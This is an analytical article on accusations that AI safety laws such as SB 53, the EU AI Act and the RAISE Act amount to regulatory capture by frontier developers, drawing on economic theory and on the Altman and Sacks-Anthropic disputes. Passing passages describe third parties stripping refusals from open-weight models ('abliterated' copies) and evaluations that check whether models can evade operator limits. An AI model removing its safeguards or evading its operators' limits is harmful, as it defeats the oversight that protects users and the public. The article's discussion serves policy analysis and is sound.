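# Regulatory capture claims about AI safety rules

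## What regulatory capture means and which AI safety rules are in dispute

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry bends rules or regulators towards its own interest and away from the public's. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying railways, airlines, trucking and banks. In the 2020s it became a common accusation in arguments over artificial intelligence. The largest developers, including Anthropic (maker of the Claude models) and OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), publicly support rules that would require them to test their most capable systems, submit to audits and disclose their findings.

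People tend to be suspicious when an industry asks to be regulated. Critics of the AI rules use "capture" to describe two nearly opposite complaints. Some say the rules shut out smaller competitors, while others say the rules are too weak and their real purpose is to prevent stronger ones. Defenders answer that companies and lawmakers agree because the dangers are real.

### Regulation as something an industry acquires

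The modern theory comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry normally obtains regulation for itself, "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but nearly every serious discussion of capture since then cites him.

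Stigler began with the state's power to coerce, which no private citizen has. An industry can use that power to seek four things: money, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products (or in favour of complementary ones), and fixed prices. Stigler argued that industries with political influence often ask for something other than money because a subsidy attracts newcomers, who then claim a share of it, while a barrier to entry keeps the gains with existing firms. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the regulator of American airlines, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since Congress created the board in 1938.

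Democracies put up with this because the losses are spread over many people, while the gains go to a few firms. Stigler's recurring example was the quota on oil imports, which cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 each for a population of roughly 200 million. Almost nobody will study oil policy to save $25, let alone organise against it, but a refiner with millions at stake will hire lobbyists, give to campaigns and remember how each representative voted. Elections are also infrequent and bundle every issue together, whereas in ordinary markets people can choose often and only on what concerns them. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries therefore gains their determined opposition and very little gratitude from other voters.

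This mechanism is usually called "concentrated benefits and diffuse costs", which is Stigler's argument but not his wording. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) applies the phrase to technology rules, which he expects to favour established firms such as Google and Facebook.

Stigler thought that small firms have more influence in a legislature than in a market, so the biggest firms don't get everything they want. Retellings of his account often omit this. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent. An exemption for small companies in an AI law is therefore consistent with Stigler's theory, though it is evidence against the simpler claim that the largest companies write the law for themselves.

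Stigler's evidence for the theory was thin. He found that in the 1930s, American states allowed heavier trucks where railway hauls were longer and trucks competed least with trains, and he read this as a sign of railway influence. Carrigan and Coglianese give another explanation, from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, that also fits the pattern. States with long hauls may have had fewer people per square mile, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people on emptier roads. Stigler also did not foresee the sweeping deregulation of airlines and trucking that followed within about a decade.

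Sam Peltzman, the economist who formalised Stigler's theory, later offered a milder version. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports his view that rules that do some good for health or safety can still damage competition. Large drug companies can afford to prove a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010, was meant to make banks safer, but it drove many small banks out of business. Peltzman's version suits the AI dispute better than Stigler's because it separates the question of whether a rule favours large firms from the question of whether the public would be better off without it.

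Stigler wrote about industries and their regulators. Ernesto Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviews the later literature, including work on officials who move between government and industry, lobbying through information, and coercive pressure. *Regulation and Regulatory Capture* uses Dal Bó's broad definition of economic regulation, which includes every form of state intervention in the economy. Under that definition, an industry can capture a legislature as well as an agency. The broad definition is the one that matters for AI because much of the argument is about the text of laws, before any regulator has had time to become lenient.

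### Too heavy for rivals or too light for everyone

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) gives the most careful definition. It reserves the term for regulation that industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself", repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone alleging capture therefore has to say what the public interest is, in terms that others can contest, and show that the industry pushed for the result. A rule that happens to suit a company isn't enough to prove capture. Carpenter and Moss also set a demanding standard of proof, which they think most accusations of capture fail to meet.

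Carpenter and Moss also distinguish two opposite kinds of capture. In entry-barrier capture, the kind Stigler described, established firms obtain rules that burden their competitors more than themselves. Carpenter and Moss call the other kind corrosive capture, in which an industry weakens, delays or displaces rules that would bind it. They think most of the plausible cases of recent decades are corrosive. One of their examples is pre-emption, the overriding of state law by federal law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised, and did not replace those laws with anything as strict.

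The two kinds of capture should lead AI companies to support different rules. Under entry-barrier capture, the leading companies should favour duties that are expensive to meet and want them to apply to smaller rivals. The harm would be fewer competitors. Under corrosive capture, the same companies should favour duties that cost them little, oppose those that would change their conduct, and welcome a mild national law that overrides stricter state ones. The harm would be unchecked danger. Critics who call a law crushing and critics who call it toothless cannot both be right about the same duty on the same company.

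Both claims can be true of the same law. A reporting requirement might do nothing for safety and still impose a fixed cost that matters little to a large company but burdens a start-up. Different provisions of a law can also have opposing effects, so it makes more sense to assess capture provision by provision than for the whole statute.

Capture also varies in degree. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence has made a regulation less beneficial but the public still gains from having it, and strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new scheme. Weak capture is a reason to amend a law. Strong entry-barrier capture may be a reason to repeal it, while strong corrosive capture is a reason to adopt stricter rules.

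A letter from 1892 shows what corrosive capture might look like and how easy it is to read too much into the evidence. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first federal railway regulator. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss object that it records one interested man's prediction and contains no direct evidence of what the commission later did. The same caution applies to AI executives' remarks about the regulation they would like.

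Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) write in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* that most people who use the term "regulatory capture" about AI mean the kind Stigler described. They also doubt the sincerity of some of the accusers, namely companies and investors whose own interests the charge serves. But the 17 AI policy experts they interviewed, from universities, government and civil society, worried mainly about capture that leads to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that stress some aims at the expense of others. The interviews cannot establish that any of this happened, but they do show that specialists and public commentators often mean different things by "capture".

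### Who knows, and who else wants the rule

Information capture occurs when a regulator depends on an industry for knowledge, so the industry may not need to press anyone for favours. Wei and colleagues break it down into agenda-setting (deciding which problems and measurements officials treat as important), information management (releasing some facts and withholding others) and overload. Of their 17 interviewees, 15 brought up agenda-setting and 9 brought up information management. Dickinson notes in passing that agencies turn to industry experts because they lack the expertise and resources to regulate new technologies comprehensively.

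The problem is acute in AI because the companies that train the leading models know more about them than any official does. Yet a government that refused to listen to them would write worse rules. Wei and colleagues accept that some industry participation is unavoidable and desirable, and they count it as capture only when the outcome goes against the public interest. Information capture can involve companies exaggerating a danger that only they claim to be able to manage, or playing down one that would be expensive to fix. Carpenter and Moss suspect that playing down dangers is easier to organise when influence works through shared assumptions and vocabulary, since every firm gains from lighter rules, while a barrier to entry helps some firms and hurts others.

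In the late 1970s, the economist Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed federal regulations for the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a White House body. He expected businesses to unite against expensive rules, but some were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of the rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle explained this with the laws that close American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competition shuts for the day. Regulators like the laws because they are easy to administer. Yandle thought that businesses seeking favorable rules are most successful when they tie their efforts to a genuine public concern.

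In the AI debate, people who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI would be the Baptists, and a company that expects to gain from the rules would be the bootlegger. The analogy is loose because one company can fill both roles at once, with staff who sincerely fear the technology and investors who would enjoy less competition. The theory is about who supports a rule, and the bootleggers' profits have no bearing on whether drinking on Sundays does harm. Yandle himself called the theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999).

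### What the AI rules regulate

The laws in dispute mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts, whereas older systems each did a single job. A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models and falls under the rules.

A legislature cannot easily write "most capable" into a statute, so it uses a stand-in, the amount of computation that went into training the model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetical step such as one multiplication. A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a rule applies. Engineers often estimate the total for today's language models as

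training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens,

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and the tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text comes to about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP, so this model would be over the European line. California's SB 53 starts at 10²⁶, so there the same model would be under it. A threshold is simple to check and hard to argue with. It is also only a proxy, since a better training method can produce a more capable model from less computation. Where the line sits decides who bears the duties, which is why both kinds of capture claim keep coming back to it.

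A safety evaluation is a test for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Testers might check whether a model can give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, break into computer networks, or evade the limits its operators have set. The result depends heavily on how the test was run. A model that fails at a task may succeed with better tools, more tries or its refusals switched off, so a reassuring result can mean either that the model is safe or that the testing wasn't thorough.

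A safety framework is a company's written policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a test finds one. The policy might say, for example, that the company will not sell a model able to give serious help with a weapon until certain protections are in place. If the company writes its own framework and the law only requires it to publish and follow that framework, the law's effect depends largely on how specific the framework is.

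A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a company's models or audits its safety practices, so that others don't have to take the developer's word for everything. The evaluator still needs access to the model, and somebody has to pay for the work. Wei and colleagues list "private regulator capture" among their mechanisms, meaning industry influence over auditors and standards bodies.

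Open-weight models are models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Other developers can build on them without paying to train their own from scratch, which makes open-weight models a source of competition for companies that sell access to closed ones. But once the parameters are public, the original developer cannot recall them or stop users from removing the model's safeguards. A duty to control what happens to a model after release is awkward for a company that keeps the model on its own servers, and may be impossible for one that has published it. Some people can therefore see this duty as a sensible precaution while others see it as a ban on a rival business model.

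### The rules in dispute

The texts at issue range from statutes already in force to a draft that a company wrote.

| Rule | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents; the voluntary code sets out one way to comply | Duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025; the Act dates the European Commission's power to fine their developers from August 2026 |
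| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers must publish their safety policies and report safety incidents to the state | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Safety duties for frontier developers under state law | State legislation that began in the Illinois Senate |
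| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Safety duties for frontier developers at national level, in wording the company proposes | A company's draft |
| House FRONTIER Act | National rules for frontier AI | A bill of the US House of Representatives |

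## The case that safety rules protect large AI companies from competitors

The disputed rules require companies to write policies, run tests and file reports, which costs money. The entry-barrier argument starts with who can afford this. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has published one of the fullest versions of the argument, and other critics have added points about audits and open-weight models. The combined argument has five steps.

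1. Testing and auditing are largely fixed costs. A company needs much the same specialists, test suites and lawyers whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million.
2. Large companies absorb fixed costs easily. If compliance cost $5 million a year (a figure chosen only for the arithmetic), it would take 0.07 percent of the revenue of a company earning $7 billion and 10 percent of the revenue of a company earning $50 million.
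3. Legislators know less about the technology than the leading companies do, so they tend to copy what those companies already do. Habits that a large company adopted voluntarily then become conditions that every newcomer has to meet.
4. Developers of open-weight models cannot control how people use them after release. They may be unable to meet some duties at any price.
5. Fewer companies enter the market, and those already in it face less pressure to cut prices or improve.

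A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more. R Street calls this "raising rivals' costs", a term from economics. It also says large companies have a political advantage because they have already paid to set up lobbying operations, while entrepreneurs who have not yet started a company have no one to represent them.

Safety rules could create a problem for open-weight developers that money may not solve. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* describes how third parties remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests and distribute the resulting "abliterated" copies. A law that made the original developer responsible for those copies would come close to banning the publication of model weights, even if its drafters didn't intend that.

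R Street traces the motive to the leading companies' insecure position. It cites research in which the lead in generative AI passed among five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and it estimates that quality-adjusted prices have fallen about 80 percent since 2023. Companies under such pressure may look to the government for protection. R Street adds that companies also help draft rules defensively, because they expect worse ones if they stay out.

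The argument can hold even if no one is lying. R Street says many safety advocates are "undoubtedly sincere" and casts them as the Baptists in Yandle's story. It prefers private governance, in which insurers, standards bodies and rating agencies compete to certify AI systems. Credit-rating agencies are an odd model, since the banks that issued mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis paid the agencies to rate them.

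### Altman's licensing proposal

Much of the suspicion goes back to 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. The senators were already inclined to regulate. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened with a warning about what happens when "technology outpaces regulation" (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*).

Altman suggested that the government consider "licensing and testing requirements" for models above a capability threshold (The Washington Times, 2023). PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reports that he also proposed an American or global agency to license the most powerful systems. Six days later, OpenAI called for an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. The law firm Pillsbury compares the proposed authority to the International Atomic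 Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects nuclear facilities.

A licence is much stronger than a disclosure rule, because a company cannot legally operate without one, whereas a company that breaks a disclosure rule may only pay a fine. Reason, a libertarian magazine, accepted that Altman's appeal "may well be altruistic" but thought it also suggested he was a potential bootlegger, because OpenAI would help to set the standards for everyone else. Reason was equally suspicious of Microsoft, then OpenAI's main investor, whose president Brad Smith defended licensing by comparing it to a driving test.

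Two facts complicate that reading. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a persistent critic of the industry, had no leading model to protect, yet he testified beside Altman and also wanted an agency that could review AI programs before and after release. In its statement six days after the hearing, OpenAI said that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a high threshold without licences or audits. Critics could reply that a start-up hoping to challenge OpenAI would eventually have to cross that threshold.

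In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists theory to AI in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His bootleggers were chief executives who would profit if the government protected a small cartel of approved suppliers from start-ups and open-source software. That autumn Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of attempting regulatory capture. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, said some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. In 2024 Ng, LeCun and Andreessen's firm opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed.

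These men also had commercial interests. Meta was the leading American publisher of open-weight models, Andreessen's firm invested in AI start-ups, and Ng ran a fund that created them. Those interests don't make them wrong, and it would be inconsistent to dismiss their argument on that basis while rejecting the same objection to Altman's.

Congress never created the agency. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he urged lawmakers to keep doing what had worked and "not make a silly mistake". Fortune (2025) called this testimony "worlds away" from his appearance two years earlier. The reversal fits poorly with both the claim that he wanted a licence to shield his company from competitors and the claim that he wanted it because powerful models were dangerous. He stopped asking for it just as cheap rivals such as the Chinese company DeepSeek were catching up and models were becoming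 more powerful.

### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

By 2025 the main target of these claims had changed from OpenAI to Anthropic. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) wrote that signs of "situational awareness" in AI systems point to something complex inside them that nobody can fully explain or predict, which he called "inherently very scary".

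David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", replied to Clark on X. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said it was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

Sacks's first sentence is about motive and his second is about cause and effect, so they need different evidence. He was writing in October 2025, about two weeks after California's governor signed SB 53. The law did not take effect until January 2026, so the cost of complying with it wasn't hurting start-ups when he wrote.

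Clark called the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he said that Anthropic preferred a national standard and had backed the Californian bill only because Congress had not acted. He argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit "the entire ecosystem", and compared disclosure to the labels on food, medicine and aircraft. The comparison with food is fair enough, but medicines and aircraft need government approval before anyone can sell them, which is much closer to Altman's licence than to a label.

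A week after Sacks's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2025), published a longer reply, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with annual gross revenue below $500 million, and said Anthropic had supported that exemption and "in fact proposed an early version of it". He also wrote that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so damaging them would make no sense.

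The exemption is the stronger of Amodei's two points. By his own account, Anthropic's revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, fourteen times the cut-off, so the company was supporting a duty that applied to itself but not to small firms. His argument about customers is weaker because it doesn't distinguish customers from rivals. Anthropic could want start-ups that build products on Claude to succeed and still want those that train models to replace Claude to fail.

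Others with a stake soon joined in. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Hoffman, whose investment firm had backed Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys". Elon Musk, who owns the rival developer xAI, endorsed Sacks. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, accused safety groups of using their influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". His complaint was that one state was setting national policy, which could be true even if the law did not hinder competition. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, described the idea that safety talk is merely a commercial tactic as a convenient argument for those who want AI to develop faster.

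Sacks repeated the charge in September 2026, after leaving the post, in response to Amodei's proposal that the leading companies slow down together. The conservative columnist Erick Erickson sided with Sacks in Townhall. Erickson wrote that audits are fixed costs, while liability (having to pay for the harm a product causes) grows with what the product does. Amodei had asked Congress for audits and had not mentioned liability. A company that wanted to burden its rivals more than itself would prefer audits, but Erickson is inferring that preference from Amodei's silence on liability.

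Erickson is less convincing when he claims that an approval process keyed to model size would let Anthropic through and keep start-ups out. Developers of models below a size threshold are normally exempt, so the threshold harms a start-up only once it needs a model large enough to exceed it. Erickson disclosed at the end of the column that Anthropic's own Claude had written nearly all of it and had concluded that the company was seeking regulatory capture. The agreement of a chatbot he had asked to "pull the threads together" adds nothing to the evidence.

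Max von Thun, Europe director of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, told Tom's Hardware that many of the views about AI safety are "very genuinely held", but he still saw a conflict of interest. The leading companies are spending enormous sums and "don't have huge moats", meaning that customers could easily leave them for something cheaper. Von Thun therefore opposes letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Unlike Sacks and R Street, he wants more public regulation. He points to the EU AI Act and would add competition rules that make it easier for customers to switch.

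### Why AI might be prone to capture

Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (AI & Society, 2025) gives general reasons to expect regulatory capture: the technology is complex, the stakes are high, and a few large companies hold most of the power. Dickinson draws a similar list from the same literature: rapid innovation, a gap in knowledge between industry and regulators, and concentrated resources. He adds that outsiders need technical fluency even to ask a useful question about these systems, let alone write a rule.

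Complexity helps an industry by making officials depend on its companies for advice. High stakes make voters willing to accept strict measures, and Metcalf notes that 62 to 79 percent of people in surveys support regulating AI. Concentration lets a few companies coordinate easily and keep most of what they gain. Metcalf also reviews proposals for preventing capture and finds them inadequate.

These are reasons for caution, as Metcalf presents them, but they cannot prove that any particular law resulted from capture. They also don't favour the entry-barrier argument over the argument that companies seek weak rules, since a company can use its superior knowledge to obtain either expensive rules or weak ones.

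### Meatpackers and airlines

Critics of AI regulation often cite two American precedents. The first is the claim that the big Chicago meatpackers welcomed federal inspection because it would ruin their small competitors. The historian Gabriel Kolko made this case in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), and part of it holds up well. Several European governments banned American pork in the 1880s, and large packers wanted a government stamp that would reopen those markets. Kolko argued that the large packers later favoured extending inspection to smaller firms that had avoided it.

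The Meat Inspection Act of 1906 is a weaker example of large companies using regulation against smaller rivals. Senator Albert Beveridge wanted packers to pay for the inspectors and print the packing date on cans. *Pure Food* (1989), by James Harvey Young, describes how the packers and their allies in the House of Representatives defeated both proposals. Taxpayers covered the inspections at $3 million a year, and the bill dropped the dating requirement. Packers trying to burden small rivals with fixed costs would have had good reason to keep the fees. The law also covered only meat that crossed state or national borders, so butchers who sold locally escaped federal inspection until 1967. The packers' success in removing expensive duties looks more like corrosive capture than like a barrier to entry.

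A better example of meat inspection as a barrier is a Minnesota law that protected small local firms from large distant ones. *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection and Antitrust* (1992), by the economist Gary Libecap, traces the early inspection laws to a struggle between the Chicago packers, who shipped refrigerated beef across the country, and the local slaughterhouses they were displacing. Minnesota required inspectors in the state to examine animals within 24 hours before slaughter, which made it impossible to sell beef there from cattle killed in Chicago. The Supreme Court struck the law down in 1890.

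The second precedent is the Civil Aeronautics Board, and the evidence that it kept out competitors is much stronger. Stigler's observation about new trunk airlines remained true until deregulation in 1978. A Senate subcommittee under Edward Kennedy found that the board received 79 applications from companies wanting to enter the industry between 1950 and 1974 and granted none. Airlines that flew only within California were outside the board's control, and they charged about half as much as regulated airlines on routes of similar length.

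The airlines lobbied for the 1938 Act, though Erickson describes them as taking over the people enforcing a law they could not repeal. The Act itself gave existing carriers their routes automatically and required newcomers to prove that the public needed them, so nobody had to corrupt the board to create a barrier to entry. The historian Thomas McCraw, in *Prophets of Regulation* (1984), set this kind of regulation in the context of the Depression, when many legislators feared ruinous competition more than they feared cartels. Most of the large airlines later opposed deregulation, with United as the main exception.

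The airline case is therefore a serious reason to worry about licences. It is much less relevant to SB 53, because a new company doesn't have to persuade Californian officials that another AI model is needed.

Dickinson mentions another, smaller licensing case. In 1901 Minnesota began to require elevator operators in cities of more than 50,000 people to be licensed. The following year a new union, which claimed to represent 90 percent of its city's elevator men, announced that it would next try to stop anyone without a licence from operating an elevator. The announcement clearly shows that the workers had an interest in keeping others out, but not whether the licence kept out competent people or only dangerous ones.

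### From motive to exclusion

The weakest step in the entry-barrier argument is the inference from the companies' motives to the rules' effects. Nearly everyone in the dispute can agree that Anthropic and OpenAI would profit from having fewer competitors, but this doesn't show that the rules they support will leave them with fewer. Neither influence alone nor an executive's hope of gain counts as capture under the definition that Wei and colleagues use.

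Evidence of exclusion comparable to Kennedy's 79 applications might be a developer that abandoned a model because of an audit requirement, a start-up that deliberately stayed under a threshold, or investors who cited the law when they withdrew. Sacks, Erickson and R Street argue from incentives instead. R Street's own figures on falling prices and changes in which companies lead suggest that companies could still enter the market, though most of that competition came before the laws took effect.

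More recent figures also suggest that the rules have not shut out competitors so far. In a September 2026 report cited by Tom's Hardware, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated that leading open-weight models were just over four months behind the best closed American ones and that the gap had narrowed. By then the European duties had applied for a year and SB 53 for eight months. This is weak evidence, because many of the open-weight developers are Chinese and the rules are still new. The rules might also prevent someone from building an open-weight model later.

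The difference between motive and effect also counts against the companies' defenders, because a rule can shut out competitors even if everyone who supported it was sincere. Amodei's good intentions would not make up for a badly designed law. The $500 million exemption does help his case, because it means the argument about costs hardly applies to small firms.

A revenue exemption does not help a large company that publishes its models. Erickson names Meta as the competitor with the most to lose, and Meta made more than $60 billion in profit in the year before he wrote. Meta can afford audits, but a duty to control a model after release could hurt it, because neither the exemption nor a large compliance department would make that duty possible to meet.

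## The case that companies back weak rules to prevent strong ones

Critics who allege corrosive capture think AI companies fear governments more than start-ups. A government could require licences for their models, block a release or make them pay for the harm a model causes. A company that expects such rules has a reason to support milder ones first. Once a mild law exists, legislators can tell voters they have dealt with the problem, and anyone who wants a stricter law has to explain why the first one isn't enough. In TechTarget's *Fears grow about big tech guiding U.S. AI policy*, the security expert Bruce Schneier says more bluntly that he doesn't want "ax murderers writing the murder code laws".

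The critics describe four ways a company can try to prevent strong rules. It can endorse duties it already meets, or draw attention to future catastrophes and away from present harms. It can offer oversight by evaluators it chooses in place of a regulator. It can accept a mild federal rule in exchange for the removal of stricter state ones.

### Why sincere staff may not change the advice

Companies can end up backing weak rules without anyone planning it. Training a frontier model costs so much that a developer depends on investors and on the technology companies that supply its computing power, and these backers expect a return. A policy team that proposed a rule likely to keep the company's best model off the market would be asking executives to risk that return. Executives could veto the proposal, but often they won't need to, because employees can guess which ideas are welcome. People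 who joined the company out of fear of the technology may sincerely believe their public warnings and still recommend only rules the company can accept. A think-tank leader told Wei and colleagues that self-interested actors can "accidentally or purposely" co-opt the positions of people in industry who genuinely support regulation.

Profit doesn't always push against safety, since customers avoid unreliable products. In a September 2026 Associated Press report, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, an analyst at the investment-data firm PitchBook suggested that the companies' cautious talk was meant to please investors before the companies went public. OpenAI's spokeswoman pointed out that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, which presumably cost it money. But a company can end its own pause whenever it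 likes, so profit pressure should show most clearly in its attitude to rules that someone else enforces.

### What policy experts told Wei and colleagues

Much lobbying happens in private, so researchers studying it have to ask people who have watched it. Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews online in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former. Five were with academics and other researchers, and ten were with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. One of the 17 was a group interview. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. They showed interviewees a list of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

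| Channel of influence | What companies do | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer officials towards some problems, measurements and solutions | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials at meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund researchers and influence what they study | 10 |
| Information management | Release some facts and withhold others | 9 |
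| Status | Benefit from officials' deference to prestigious executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence journalists or pay for coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give to campaigns or offer officials other favours | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay the work of standards bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Swamp officials with comments | 1 |
| Private threats | Threaten officials with lawsuits or bad publicity | 0 |

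The high figure for agenda-setting covers several complaints. Many of the examples were arguments against regulating at all, such as the claim that rules would help China win an AI race. Some interviewees came closer to describing corrosive capture when they said that company safety policies and voluntary promises were in effect setting the agenda for regulation. Companies using AI policy against their competitors came up in only three interviews. In one of them, an economist said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars.

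The study records what informed outsiders believed in early 2024, before any of the American laws in dispute had passed. Wei and colleagues did not choose interviewees at random, and the list may have prompted people to name channels they would not otherwise have mentioned. Most interviewees did not think US policy already reflected capture, and Wei and colleagues caution against concluding that it did. They also cite a count of Washington lobbyists in which industry organisations hired 85 percent of those working on AI in 2023. That is firmer evidence that industry tried to influence policy, but it doesn't show which rules the lobbyists wanted.

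### Duties the company already meets

A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, so that they avoid new spending on compliance while their competitors have to meet the same standard. The remark fits both kinds of capture.

It can be hard to tell whether a voluntary commitment changes what a company does. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments with the White House, including better testing and more sharing of information about risks. For *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024), MIT Technology Review asked the companies what they had done and had outside experts review the answers. The companies were doing more to probe their models for flaws, but Rishi Bommasani of Stanford said it wasn't clear whether they would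 have taken such measures anyway.

Once a voluntary practice is written into law, a company can no longer drop it when it becomes inconvenient without risking penalties. A law that requires nothing new when it passes might therefore still matter later, when competition gives companies a reason to cut back on testing.

### Future catastrophes and present harms

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, says in the Los Angeles Times report that talk of existential risk (the danger that AI could destroy humanity) is once again drawing attention away from risks that exist today. Her example is military AI, where "these systems are already used to kill people". An AI ethics researcher had similarly complained to Wei and colleagues that officials overlook the use of AI in policing, warfare and surveillance when they concentrate on text and image generation.

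The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, applies the argument to 2023 in *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*. It says that fear of existential risk often drew attention away from passing new rules and enforcing existing law against companies. It quotes Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, who said in London that November that other AI threats were "currently causing harm" and also demanded action. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on addiction and the loss of skills as neglected risks of AI, compares the way corporate-led work influences safety priorities to regulatory capture.

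AI Now's own account of California's vetoed SB 1047 fits poorly with this argument. If warnings of catastrophe served mainly to keep regulators away from the companies, the companies should have been comfortable with a bill that addressed catastrophic harm from the largest models but not discrimination or surveillance. Instead, much of the industry fought it, and Anthropic offered only hedged support. It is more plausible that companies are happy to discuss catastrophe but object when the discussion leads to binding duties.

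Some of the heaviest lobbying also came from people who dismissed the warnings about AI. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* cites Andreessen, IBM and Meta, all opponents of regulation, and counts thirty lobbyists at Meta. By that account, people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about its future harms have the same opponents.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads an AI safety advocacy group, fears the catastrophes that Shoker thinks get too much attention, but he is just as suspicious of the companies. He says in the Los Angeles Times report that their talk serves to "dissipate and redirect" political will that could have achieved something good. He objects to the remedy the companies offer, which is mostly outside testing on terms they help to set.

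### Chosen evaluators in place of a regulator

Conrad Stosz used to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body to which companies can voluntarily submit models for testing. He observes in the Los Angeles Times report that the companies were promising to set the terms of their own audits and choose the auditors, rather than asking for more oversight from the center. Erickson, writing from the political right in Townhall, likewise wants Congress to ask "who hired the man wearing the badge".

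Stosz now works for Transluce, an evaluator that has tested systems for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and he chairs a forum that is drafting best practices for the field. Organisations like his could get more business if companies used embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. His doubts about whether these evaluators would stay independent deserve some weight because they may go against his organisation's interest.

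At the end of September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document pledging to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) took the document as a sign that no government regulation would follow for now. It also found that evaluators had much less power than the companies they assessed and faced potential conflicts of interest. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer quoted at length in thezvi's blog post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thinks that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price if the government did not license them.

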